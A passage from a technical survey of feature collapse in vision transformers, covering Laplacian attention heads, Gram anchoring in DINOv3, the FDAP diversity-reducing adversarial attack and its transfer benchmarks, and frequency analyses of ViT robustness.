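For the tokens 0 and 10, the weighted averages were 3 and 6, so a Laplacian head computes −3 and 4. If $W$ multiplies these by −0.5 and the residual connection adds them to the original tokens, the tokens become 1.5 and 8, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 6.5. If $W$ multiplies by 0.5 instead, the tokens become −1.5 and 12, and the gap grows to 13.5. A Laplacian head can therefore bring tokens together or push them apart, depending on the weights it learns.

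The eigenvalue analysis from the previous section shows why these heads control the spread among tokens. With a Laplacian head, the growth factor $1+\lambda_W\lambda_A$ becomes

$$1 + \lambda_W(1-\lambda_A).$$

The mean component has $\lambda_A = 1$, so its factor is 1 and it stays unchanged whatever the weights are. In the earlier two-token example, the difference between the tokens has $\lambda_A = 0.2$, so $\lambda_W = -0.5$ multiplies it by 0.6 in every layer, leaving 0.2% of it after 12 layers. As shown earlier, an ordinary head with the same weights mainly shrinks the mean.

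Zhang and Papyan trained ViT-B with different numbers of Laplacian heads, up to all 12 in each block. The change adds no parameters, and they kept the training recipe the same. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Laplacian heads per block | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.45 | 82.73 | 82.70 | 82.47 | 82.40 | 82.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.12 | 75.81 | 76.39 | 76.80 | 76.83 | 77.04 |

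The tokens became more alike as accuracy rose. Zhang and Papyan found both the steeper rise in cosine similarity described earlier and an increase in $1/\rho$, the size of the mean token relative to the typical deviation from it.

As they added Laplacian heads, the share of the final tokens' variance within images fell sharply, and the share between classes rose substantially. With six or fewer of these heads, images of the same class still differed from one another much more than the classes did, but with more heads, the differences between classes became nearly as large or larger. This is good for a classifier, which needs to separate classes and doesn't need most of the differences within an image.

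The results don't prove that the similarity caused the improvement. Similarity kept rising as Laplacian heads were added, but with strong stochastic depth, ImageNet accuracy peaked at three Laplacian heads and then fell by 0.4 points. With weaker stochastic depth, accuracy rose almost steadily. The flexibility argument also applies here, since a network with both kinds of head can adjust the mean component and the token differences more directly. Still, the network with 12 Laplacian heads had much more similar tokens than the ordinary network and was 0.87 points more accurate, so greater similarity doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

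Zhang and Papyan cite a study of graph networks by Wu and colleagues (2023) that helps reconcile the two sets of results. In that account, smoothing removes noise but also mixes signals that should stay separate, and it does harm only when the mixing outweighs the noise reduction. Suppose each of 100 patches on a dog provides evidence of strength 1 for the label "dog", plus an independent error of typical size 3. A single patch is unreliable, but the average of all 100 has a typical error of only 0.3. If the average also includes 100 patches of lawn, each providing evidence of strength −1, the evidence cancels to zero. Whether attention helps therefore depends on which tokens it averages.

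### One label per image or one per patch

Image classification assigns one label to the whole image, so it does no harm if all the tokens support that label. But semantic segmentation assigns a label to every pixel. If all the patch tokens were identical, a classifier applied to each one separately would give a dog and the lawn around it the same label.

Zhang and Papyan tested both tasks with ViT-S models they trained without labels. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They measured segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. The results are then averaged over the classes. ADE20K is a collection of scenes with labelled regions.

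| Laplacian heads per block (of 6) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 72.08 | 73.05 | 73.34 | 73.12 | 72.94 |
| ADE20K mIoU (%) | 30.27 | 31.05 | 32.11 | 31.83 | 30.04 |

With three Laplacian heads, both scores improved. With all six, classification was still better than the baseline, but segmentation was not. The segmentation drop, from 30.27 to 30.04, is well within the variation between runs (the standard deviation was about 1 point for the six-head models), so it is only weak evidence that segmentation tolerates less smoothing.

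The experiment also doesn't cleanly test token similarity. In these models, Zhang and Papyan measured smoothing by the number of directions needed to account for nearly all the variance among an image's tokens. That number fell, but the variance along the leading directions grew, so the tokens may not have moved closer together. Maps of the three leading directions showed the outlines of objects more clearly with Laplacian heads, so at least some useful differences between tokens survived.

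Gong and colleagues' results also suggest that diversity matters more for segmentation than for classification, though not consistently. They used Swin, a ViT variant that limits attention to windows of neighbouring patches. In the large version, the diversity losses raised ImageNet accuracy only from 87.3% to 87.4%, but raised ADE20K mIoU from 52.0% to 53.1%. A smaller version gained only 0.3 points on ADE20K, with an uncertainty of 0.2.

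### Patch features in long self-supervised training

The clearest case of harmful similarity comes from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), Meta's report on a ViT with 7 billion parameters trained on unlabelled images. The model's classification accuracy improved throughout training, but its segmentation performance began to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

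To find out why, they compared the final token of one patch with those of all the others. After 200,000 steps, the patches with a high cosine similarity to it formed a smooth, well-localised region. By 600,000 steps, the number of irrelevant patches similar to it had grown. Patch tokens also grew more similar to the class token. The model had registers and the norms of its patch tokens remained stable, so high-norm tokens were not the cause.

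The similarity grew at the output over the course of training, not from one layer to the next, so this isn't quite feature collapse as defined here. But it shows what can go wrong if the wrong tokens become alike, and that classification accuracy may not reveal the problem.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the pattern of similarities from an earlier stage of training. Let $X_S$ hold the patch tokens of the current network and $X_G$ those of an earlier copy, all scaled to length one. The added loss is

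$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\|_F^2 .$$

Each entry of $X_S X_S^\top$ is the cosine between two patch tokens, so the loss is zero if every pair is as similar as it was in the earlier copy. The tokens can change as long as these cosines do not. Suppose two patches of grass had a cosine of 0.9 in the earlier copy, and a patch of grass and a patch of dog had a cosine of 0.1. Gong and colleagues' cosine loss would make even the two grass patches less similar. Gram anchoring keeps the grass patches similar to each other and prevents the dog patch from becoming similar to them.

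Siméoni and colleagues applied this loss only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. ADE20K mIoU rose from 50.3% to 53.6%, and reached 55.7% when the earlier copy processed the images at twice the resolution and its feature maps were shrunk back to the normal size. Shrinking the maps smooths the features over neighbouring patches, so even segmentation can benefit from some smoothing. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.2% to 88.0%. A copy taken at a million steps worked less well because its patch features had already deteriorated.

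Siméoni and colleagues saw the problem in long training runs of models larger than ViT-L, but *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that segmentation got worse during training with all sixteen self-supervised methods it tested. Overfitting to the training images doesn't explain the decline, because when a model was trained and tested on the same collection, its final version still scored 4 points lower than the best earlier one. *CODI* (2026) treats the decline as a known problem and tries to prevent it by changing what the network predicts for each patch during training.

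Dai and colleagues traced the decline to two causes. In some models, including DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, patches from different classes became harder to separate. In others, the features of patches from many images came to occupy too few directions. According to their theory, a simple classifier labels patches reliably if the spread within each class is smaller than the distance to the nearest other class. Similarity alone is therefore a poor guide to either problem, because it helps when the patches belong to the same class but does harm when they don't.

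### Agreement and lost information

The same distinction applies to whole images. Suppose a network turns every token of every dog photograph into (1, 0) and every token of every cat photograph into (0, 1). A classifier can then tell dogs from cats perfectly. If the network instead turns every token of both kinds of photograph into (1, 1), no classifier can tell them apart. All three measures of similarity within an image indicate complete collapse in both cases, so only a comparison between images shows whether the tokens still contain information about the class.

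The third premise is therefore too strong for classification. By the end of the network, the evidence for the label can lie entirely in what the tokens of an image share. The premise is more plausible for earlier layers, where merging the tokens for the hands and the dog toy might destroy evidence that later blocks have yet to use. In Zhang and Papyan's ImageNet models, the extra similarity was concentrated in the deeper layers, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of merging tokens early. Whether an adversarial perturbation does harm by making tokens alike depends on where in the network it does so and on what the tokens become, since tokens that converge on the right class would leave the answer unchanged.

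## An attack that pushes tokens together

The fourth premise is that a small perturbation can make tokens so much more alike that the network's answer changes. Gao and colleagues tested this with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation (FDAP), an attack that searches for the change to an image that most reduces feature diversity in the middle layers of a ViT. The search uses neither the correct label nor the model's prediction, so any change in the prediction must come from the perturbation's effect on the intermediate features.

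FDAP tests the premise by having the attacker decide in advance to push tokens together, then checking whether the loss rises. An ordinary attack can't test it this way because it raises the loss by whatever means it finds.

### What the search asks of the tokens

Let $f_k(x+\delta)$ be the tokens of the perturbed image at layer $k$, and $S$ the set of layers under attack. Among the perturbations within the size limit, Gao and colleagues look for the one that maximises

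$$J(\delta) = -\sum_{k\in S}\big[\log r(f_k(x+\delta))\big]^{\beta},$$

where $r$ is feature diversity, the distance between the tokens and their mean component. The logarithm makes proportional changes count equally. With $\beta = 1$, halving a layer's diversity from 200 to 100 is worth as much as halving it from 20 to 10. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to layers whose diversity is still high.

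Because $r^2$ is the sum of the squared distances $\|x_i-\bar x\|^2$, its slope with respect to a single token is simple:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i} = \frac{x_i-\bar x}{r}.$$

Lowering $r$ therefore pulls each token directly towards the mean token, with the strongest pull on the tokens furthest away. The attacker can change only pixels, so the tokens can move only in ways that a small change to the image can produce. The objective does not determine where the mean token ends up, so the tokens could gather around a vector that still indicates the right class.

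### Why after the second normalisation

Gao and colleagues measure token diversity after the second of a block's two normalisations, which comes after attention has averaged the tokens and before the feed-forward network. They give two reasons for choosing this point. First, they argue that the model's answer depends more on the main path of tokens through the block than on the feed-forward network's output. Second, tokens taken directly after the residual addition are not yet normalised, so their distribution differs from what the next operation receives.

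The second reason is better. Without normalisation, a perturbation could lower $r$ by shrinking every token, and the next normalisation would undo the change. After normalisation, $r$ can fall only if the tokens point in more similar directions. For 196 tokens with 768 coordinates, ignoring the learned scale and shift, $r$ is about 274 at a mean cosine of 0.5 and about 123 at 0.9.

The argument about the main path is odd, because the output of the second normalisation goes only into the feed-forward network, while the residual connection carries the unnormalised tokens past it. The attack still reaches the main path, however. Normalisation treats each token separately, so its outputs can become alike only if its inputs do too, apart from differences in their lengths and in a constant added to all of a token's coordinates.

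### Why layers 5 to 9

Gao and colleagues chose which layers to attack by using CKA to compare the layers of a DeiT-B on 50 clean images. The layers fell into three groups of similar neighbours. They interpret the features of the first group (layers 0 to 4) as containing too little information to classify the image, and those of the last group as too closely fitted to one model's classifier to be useful against another model. They therefore chose layers from the middle group, attacking layers 5 to 9 in most ViTs, which leaves two or three of the 12 blocks to process the altered tokens. In CaiT, a deeper design, the middle group began later, so they attacked layers 17 to 20. In ViT-L they attacked layers 5 to 12 because they considered the rest of its middle group too specific to the model.

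These reasons for expecting a perturbation to transfer are sensible, but they have little to do with collapse. Gao and colleagues describe the layers they chose as having high feature diversity, but as explained earlier, CKA can't show that. Attention by itself gives every token nearly the same output from layer 4 onwards, so the chosen layers presumably have diversity left to remove only because of the residual connection.

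The paper states that attacking all layers at once works less well, but its ablation study doesn't compare different choices of layer. That comparison would have tested the theory more closely. If merging tokens does harm because later blocks need the differences between them, attacking a single layer should do less damage the closer that layer is to the end of the network.

### Fooling rates on other classifiers

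Gao and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, changing each pixel value by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. They computed the perturbations on four ViT-type models and tested them on eight ViT-type models, two convolutional networks and two MLP models. The MLP models also work on image patches, but they mix information between patches with feed-forward layers instead of attention.

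For comparison, they ran eight existing attacks. The simplest, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to the usual label-based gradient steps, so each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones. The table gives fooling rates in per cent for perturbations computed on ViT-L.

| Tested on | Type | MI-FGSM | FDAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (the source) | ViT | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DeiT-B | ViT | 48.4 | 56.5 |
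| DeiT-B, distilled | ViT | 34.1 | 54.7 |
| CaiT-S | ViT | 37.7 | 55.6 |
| CaiT-XXS | ViT | 47.0 | 69.0 |
| ConViT-B | ViT | 42.4 | 50.3 |
| ConViT-S | ViT | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 24.2 | 30.9 |
| Mixer-B | MLP | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| ResMLP-24 | MLP | 53.5 | 67.2 |

On the eighth ViT-type model, TNT-S, FDAP had a fooling rate of about 40%.

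FDAP changed almost every answer of the model it was computed on, and about half or more of the answers of most other ViTs. Its advantage over MI-FGSM doesn't seem to come from a longer search. The baselines ran with default settings, but Gao and colleagues report that using FDAP's settings improved them by no more than 0.5%. Combining FDAP with MI-FGSM raised the transfer rates in the table by 2 to 9 points. The two attacks may do partly different damage, or momentum may make the search for low diversity more effective.

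A stronger baseline, PNA, also uses the label but ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights. When the perturbations were crafted on ViT-L, PNA did about as well as FDAP against TNT-S and ResNet-50, but clearly worse against CaiT-XXS, where its fooling rate was about 50%. An attack that does not exploit how attention responds to the image can therefore do nearly as well as one based on a supposed flaw in attention.

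CaiT uses LayerScale, which, according to Gao and colleagues, reduces feature collapse in most of the network but not in the last few layers. If the attack succeeded because networks were already close to collapse, it should have succeeded less often on CaiT. But it changed CaiT-S's predictions about as often as DeiT-B's, and CaiT-XXS's more often than any other target's in the table. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

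### Targets without attention

The results for the MLP models are harder to reconcile with the explanation that attention is the weak point. Mixer-B has no softmax attention, yet FDAP succeeded more often against it than against six of the seven ViTs other than the source model. FDAP's gain over MI-FGSM was also largest on Mixer-B, at almost 30 points.

Gao and colleagues attribute the high rates on MLP models to their similarity to ViTs, which also contain feed-forward layers. They say the attack transfers to convolutional networks because it weakens informative high-frequency components, which those networks need. That may be true, but it differs from the explanation about attention because it concerns the information left in the image rather than how tokens are averaged. They also expect the layers that replace attention in MLP models to let more of the high-frequency components through,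 which by their own account ought to counteract collapse.

The result shows only that a network without softmax attention can be vulnerable to the attack. The perturbation may also have made Mixer-B's tokens alike, since a feed-forward layer that mixes patches can learn to average them.

### Detection, segmentation, pose and depth

Because FDAP uses no labels, it can also produce perturbations for models that don't classify images. Gao and colleagues computed perturbations on three sizes of DeiT and applied them to four models built for other tasks. These are the results for the perturbations computed on DeiT-B.

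| Task and model | Measure | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, DETR | Average precision (%) | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| Segmentation, SegFormer | mIoU (%) | 78.6 | 29.6 |
| Human pose, ViTPose-B | Average precision (%) | 75.5 | 43.7 |
| Depth, Swin-v2-MIM | Relative error | 0.089 | 0.120 |

The size of the source made little difference. With DeiT-S, for example, detection fell to 14.8% and segmentation to 30.2%.

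These large effects show that the perturbations damage something several tasks rely on. But the comparison includes no other attack and no random noise of the same size, so it doesn't show that the damage has to involve similar tokens. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) studies models whose features serve several tasks. Attacks on the output for one task worked best on that task but transferred poorly to others, whereas an attack on the ViT's tokens caused errors across a range of uses. This suggests that the damage may come from disturbing shared features, whether or not the disturbance makes them alike.

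### Similar tokens or merely damaged ones

The fourth premise holds in one sense on the source models. Perturbations chosen to make tokens more similar, which change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, nearly always change the model's answer. It is less certain that the similarity itself causes the change.

The attack alters the tokens in two ways at once. If $R$ and $R'$ are the token differences before and after the attack, and $\bar x$ and $\bar x'$ the mean tokens, then

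$$X' - X = \mathbf 1(\bar x'-\bar x)^\top + (R'-R).$$

The objective includes only the differences, but changing the pixels to shrink them will generally move the mean token too. The network could fail because it has lost the differences or because the mean now resembles that of another class. To separate these causes, one could run the remaining blocks on the clean mean combined with the attacked differences, and then on the attacked mean combined with the clean differences. Zhang and Papyan's networks with Laplacian heads classified images well despite their similar tokens, which is good reason to suspect the mean. However, those networks learned to work with similar tokens during training, and an attacked network has not.

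A second control would damage the features as much as the attack does, but without making them more alike. Suppose two tokens of equal length point 45 degrees above and below the horizontal axis, so that their cosine is 0. An attack on diversity might turn each token 30 degrees towards the axis, which raises the cosine to 0.87. The control would turn both tokens 30 degrees in the same direction, so each moves as far as before but the two stay at right angles. If the control perturbations fooled the network just as often, the size of the damage would explain the failures, rather than the loss of diversity.

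Gao and colleagues report neither kind of control. They give fooling rates and task scores but no values of $r$ from before and after the attack, so one can't tell how far the source model's tokens converged or whether the other models' tokens converged at all. For four images, they do compare Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the regions that most influenced a prediction. With the perturbation, the maps became more uniform and focused, and some shifted to another part of the image, but these maps don't measure how similar the tokens are.

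Gao and colleagues also don't report feature diversity under attacks that use labels, so pushing tokens together may be enough to cause failure without being the usual cause. They remark that label-based attacks do slightly better than FDAP on the source model, so other objectives cause failure at least as reliably. But the success rates are so close to 100% that the comparison is little help in judging which kind of attack causes failure more easily. To find out, one would have to reduce the permitted change until the attacks began to fail, and see which failed first.

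### Comparisons since 2024

FDAP's 2024 advantage over other attacks has not held up well. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested many transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-type images and the same limit of 16 brightness levels. FDAP came ninth among the ten attacks designed for ViTs, causing errors on an average of 48.4% of images across 13 targets, which included the source model and five defences.

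The next table shows some of the ten, with a ViT as the source. The last two columns are average percentages, the first over three other transformers (PiT, Visformer and Swin) and the second over four convolutional networks.

| Attack | Source ViT | Other transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDAP | 99.3 | 46.4 | 53.7 |
| PNA with PatchOut | 95.3 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| FPR | 99.5 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
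| TGR | 99.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| ATT | 100.0 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| LL2S | 99.3 | 85.8 | 84.3 |

The other five attacks mostly change how the source model computes its output or its gradient. PatchOut updates only a random selection of patches at each step. TGR and ATT damp extreme or uneven gradients, and LL2S randomly varies the source model in several ways at once. None of the five is designed to make tokens alike, but all of them did better than FDAP on both groups of targets.

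The result for PNA reverses the order that Gao and colleagues found for most targets. Adding PatchOut may explain part of the reversal, and the source and most of the targets also differ. The benchmark's standard setting for attacks of this kind is 10 steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used 30 and say that their method needs more steps than usual. If FDAP also ran for 10 steps, the benchmark may understate how well it works. However, Wang, Ge and colleagues found in several categories that newer attacks failed to beat older ones under the same conditions, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

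The pattern within each row is more relevant to feature collapse. If FDAP exploits a weakness peculiar to attention, it should do relatively well against transformers. Instead, it did about 7 points better against convolutional networks, while TGR did equally well against both groups and ATT did better against transformers. The evidence is limited because Swin restricts attention to windows and the other two transformer targets also depart from the plain ViT design. Some of the convolutional networks, such as VGG-16, also seem easy to fool with almost any perturbation that transfers. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that low diversity is a failure mode specific to ViTs.

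FPR does almost the opposite of FDAP, but to attention maps rather than tokens. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) describes how the attack makes the source model's attention maps more varied while it computes the perturbation, and stabilises the tokens by mixing in their values from earlier steps. Dropping some attention maps instead worked less well. More varied attention maps don't necessarily mean more varied tokens, so the result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues. It does show that the success of a transfer attack can depend heavily on how one searches for the perturbation, even when the intended damage is the same.

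### Attacks on features that don't aim at similarity

Some later attacks resemble FDAP more closely because they also act on features instead of labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) presents dSVA, which trains a network to produce perturbations that disrupt the features of two ViTs. Both ViTs were trained without labels, and one mainly captures an image's structure while the other mainly captures its texture. The perturbations fooled convolutional networks, ViTs and MLP models, as FDAP's did. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, dSVA outperformed FDAP on six of the seven undefended target models that neither attack had used as a source. On ResNet-50, dSVA caused errors on 68.0% of images and FDAP on 40.4%. The exception was PiT, where dSVA caused errors on 36.5% and FDAP on 42.0%.

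dSVA comes closest to the missing control because it attacks ViT features without labels and its objective doesn't include diversity. But it doesn't match the amount of damage FDAP does to each layer, and it searches for perturbations very differently, by training a network to produce them.

*A Feature Map Adversarial Attack Against Vision Transformers* (Altoub, Mehmood and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly how a ViT could fail without its tokens merging. Altoub and colleagues averaged an image's feature maps over all 12 blocks of a ViT, then searched for a perturbation that brought this average close to that of a second image. When they perturbed a photograph of a mountain bike using a picture of a junco, a small bird, as the target, the network classified the bike as a junco. Because the averaging runs over blocks and not over tokens, a perfect match would reproduce the differences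 between the second image's tokens, so the tokens would change but remain distinct. The attack succeeded every time, but Altoub and colleagues tried only five pairs of images on a single model and did not report how similar the tokens were.

Attackers can fool a ViT even without using a transformer to find the perturbation. When Wang, Ge and colleagues tested attacks on a ViT with ResNet-50 as the source, MI-FGSM caused errors on only 14.5% of images, which fits the earlier observation that perturbations don't pass easily between the two families. BFA, which suppresses features specific to the source and strengthens those more likely to transfer, reached 52.7%. OPS, which combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the image and the perturbation, reached 90.6%. ResNet-50 has no attention or class token, so neither BFA nor OPS can have used information about how a ViT's tokens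 converge.

These comparisons answer one of the objections to FDAP as evidence. An attacker doesn't have to target token similarity to fool ViTs, and attackers who target something else now often do better. But the comparisons don't show what happens inside the model under attack. A perturbation computed on ResNet-50 might still push a ViT's tokens together, even if the attacker didn't intend it to. Success rates can't be used to check this, since they record only that the label changed. Researchers would need to measure the tokens themselves while a ViT processes images from an attack that wasn't designed to make them similar.

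## Which image frequencies fool vision transformers

Another argument for the fifth premise is that if attention is a low-pass filter, ViTs should rely on low frequencies, and perturbations at those frequencies should fool them most easily. If ViTs did fail in a characteristic band, and convolutional networks in a different one, attention would be the obvious explanation. Several groups have looked for such a band, but their results are hard to turn into claims about attention, because an image's frequencies describe variation across pixels, while attention filters variation across tokens.

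### Fine stripes and slow ramps

Image frequency is how fast brightness varies across the picture. Token frequency describes variation from patch to patch, and is usually divided only into the mean component and everything else. A pattern can have high image frequency and low token frequency, or the reverse.

Suppose a perturbation adds vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Each 16-pixel-wide patch contains exactly four repeats, so the change is identical in all 196 patches. Because the map from pixels to tokens is linear, the stripes add the same vector to every patch token. This high-frequency change to the image therefore changes only the mean component of the tokens, which is the lowest token frequency.

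A perturbation could also be a gradual brightness ramp, centred on zero, that darkens the left side of the image and lightens the right. Its image frequency is very low, but it changes the patches by different amounts. Differences between patches account for 99.5% of the ramp's squared pixel changes, and the slight slope within each patch, which is the same in every patch, accounts for the other 0.5%.

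The same calculation works for any wave with a whole number of cycles, $k$, across a 224-pixel image. From one patch to the next, the wave advances by $k/14$ of a cycle, so its average over the 14 patches in a row is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{14}\sum_{j=0}^{13} e^{2\pi i kj/14},$$

which is 1 if $k$ is a multiple of 14 and 0 otherwise. Such a wave therefore lies either wholly in the mean component or wholly in the token differences. The 4-pixel stripes have 56 cycles, a multiple of 14. With 57 cycles they would look almost the same, but they would lie wholly in the token differences. Counting both directions of the image, only one wave in 196 belongs to the mean component.

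Blurring an image therefore has a very different effect from smoothing its tokens. A filter that removes all waves of 14 cycles or more preserves the slow variation between patches but reduces the mean component to uniform brightness. Token smoothing removes that variation and keeps the mean component.

### How averaging treats a perturbation

Suppose a perturbation changes the tokens $X$ by $D = \mathbf 1 m^\top + E$, where $m$ is the average change and $E$ holds what is specific to each token. Suppose also that the attention weights $A$ stay as they were for the clean image. Leaving out normalisation and the value map, the output of attention then changes by

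$$AD = \mathbf 1 m^\top + AE .$$

Attention leaves the shared part unchanged because each row of weights adds up to one. It averages the token-specific part, which usually makes that part smaller. With the weights from the earlier two-token example (0.7 and 0.3, then 0.4 and 0.6), a change of (1, 1) stays (1, 1), but a change of (1, −1) becomes (0.4, −0.2). If attention averages 196 independent random changes with equal weights, the typical change becomes 14 times smaller.

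On this account, smoothing protects a ViT against only some perturbations. That protection is incomplete, since the residual connection adds the undamped change back and a single application of attention can enlarge token differences, as shown earlier. Still, an attacker trying to get past the averaging would benefit from changing many tokens in the same way. Such a perturbation moves the mean token but leaves feature diversity unchanged, so it doesn't cause feature collapse in the sense of lost diversity. The argument also doesn't single out an image frequency, since uniform brightening and the 4-pixel stripes both pass through the averaging unchanged.

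In reality, a perturbation also alters the attention weights. If they become $A'$, the total change is

$$A'(X+D) - AX = A'D + (A'-A)X .$$

The last term comes from mixing the clean tokens in new proportions. In the earlier example with token values 0 and 10, the first output was 3. If the perturbation swaps the two weights at that position, this term alone raises the output to 7, even if the perturbation barely changed the tokens' values. Even the shared part $m$ can change the weights, because it adds the same vector to every query, which raises the scores of tokens whose keys match that vector.

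Token similarity protects against changes to the attention weights, but averaging does not. The rows of both $A$ and $A'$ sum to one, so the mean component cancels and $(A'-A)X = (A'-A)R$, where $R$ holds the clean tokens' differences from their mean. If all tokens were equal, changing the weights would have no effect. Feature collapse would therefore make attacks through the attention weights harder.

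### Frequencies that networks use

*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of attention as a filter. Park and Kim arranged each layer's tokens in a grid and applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which accounts for the patches' positions, unlike the split into mean and differences. They then compared the strength of the highest-frequency wave on the grid with that of the constant component. Attention almost always weakened this wave and the feed-forward networks strengthened it, although in the early layers attention strengthened it too. From this and a similar analysis of ResNet, they concluded that attention is a low-pass filter and convolution is a high-pass filter.

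In a separate test, Park and Kim added random noise from narrow frequency bands to the images. High-frequency noise lowered ResNet's accuracy most, and low-frequency noise lowered the ViT's. They present this as support for their conclusion about attention, but the noise frequencies barely overlap with those in their token analysis. With 16-pixel patches, the fastest wave on the token grid repeats every 32 pixels, or 7 times across a 224-pixel image. The noise bands were each about 11 cycles wide and reached up to 112 cycles, so the whole range of the token analysis fits into the lowest band. High-frequency noise varies mostly within patches, and the map from pixels to tokens may discard much of this fine detail before the first attention layer.

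*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested which image frequencies vision transformers and convolutional networks can use. On unfiltered ImageNet photographs, ViT-B was 82.0% accurate and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 79.8%. ViT-B also did better than ResNet-50 on images with only low frequencies, but worse on images with only high frequencies. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than vision transformers do.

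Bai and colleagues suggest that the low-pass theorem of Wang and colleagues may explain the ViT's weakness. But that theorem concerns token frequency, and Bai and colleagues' own results show that a ViT can learn to use high image frequencies without changing the design of its attention layers. When they trained ViT-B to imitate a convolutional network, its accuracy rose to 83.6%, mainly because it made better use of high frequencies. CutMix, a data augmentation method that pastes a piece of one training image into another, helped most with low frequencies, while RandAugment, which applies random distortions, helped most with high ones.

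They also tried adversarial training with perturbations of at most 2 brightness levels. When they limited the perturbations to low frequencies, accuracy on clean images was 81.9%, practically the same as without them. High-frequency perturbations raised it to 83.0% and improved the use of high frequencies, and unrestricted perturbations raised it to 83.2%. (These figures measure ordinary accuracy, and Bai and colleagues returned to normal training for the last 100 of 300 passes through the data, so they say little about robustness.)

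*A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared several convolutional networks with ViT-B and Swin and found that low frequencies mattered more than high ones in both kinds of network. ViTs and convolutional networks therefore differ only in how much they rely on low frequencies.

### Attacks by frequency

A network can use a frequency band without being especially easy to fool there, so we also need to examine the perturbations themselves. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) made an early comparison of networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed PGD perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels, then applied treatments that mainly remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression and a 3-by-3 median filter, before classifying the images.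 In another test, the attacker used perturbations designed to survive such treatments. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified.

| Model | No treatment | JPEG | JPEG, anticipated | Median filter | Median filter, anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 99.5 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 99.9 | 25.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 27.9 | 85.4 | 61.4 | 95.7 |
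| VGG-16 | 99.6 | 73.8 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 96.5 |

Removing high frequencies restored the correct classification of most images for ResNet-50 but very few for ViT-B, so the perturbations against ViT-B must have done much of their damage at lower frequencies. However, the results don't divide neatly by whether a network uses attention. T2T-ViT, a transformer that builds its tokens from overlapping regions instead of separate patches, behaved like ResNet-50, while VGG-16, a convolutional network, was closer to ViT-B. How a network forms its tokens may matter more than how attention processes them. Training data may also matter, because the plain ViTs were pretrained on a much larger set of images than the other networks.

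Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that perturbations against ViTs were spread over all frequencies, while those against ResNet were concentrated in low ones, and took this as a reason why ViTs are more robust. Both parts of this interpretation are doubtful. If the ResNet perturbations had depended mainly on low frequencies, JPEG compression should not have removed their effect so easily. And as noted earlier, ViTs are no more robust than convolutional networks against white-box attacks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found the same with six such attacks.

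Standard attacks may also put convolutional networks at a disadvantage, because they change pixels directly, which tends to produce high-frequency perturbations. Kim, Kim and Lee addressed this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2024) by attacking the image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Their attack could change the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels, and they compared success rates at equal image quality.

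Attacks that changed pixels worked best against two ResNets, while attacks that changed phases worked best against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in phase or magnitude. DeiT-S was an exception, because it was most vulnerable to pixel changes. It had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, and a DeiT-S trained without this teacher was most vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers. As in Bai and colleagues' experiments, changing how a network was trained altered its frequency behaviour without replacing its attention.

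Kim and colleagues then restricted the phase changes to one frequency band at a time. Against ViT-B, the attack restricted to high frequencies worked worst and the unrestricted attack worked best, with most of its distortion at low and intermediate frequencies. Against ResNet-50, the high-frequency attack worked better than the unrestricted one. An unrestricted attack can choose any perturbation that a restricted one can, so the search evidently missed better perturbations. Comparisons between bands therefore depend partly on where a network is weak and partly on where this search works well.

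Kim and colleagues suggest that the phase attack succeeds more because its search is easier than because it targets a particular frequency band. They gradually scaled a finished perturbation from zero to full strength and tracked the final features of ViT-B and Swin-B. The features sometimes turned sharply under pixel changes but kept moving in much the same direction under phase changes. An attack that follows gradients should progress more easily along the straighter path.

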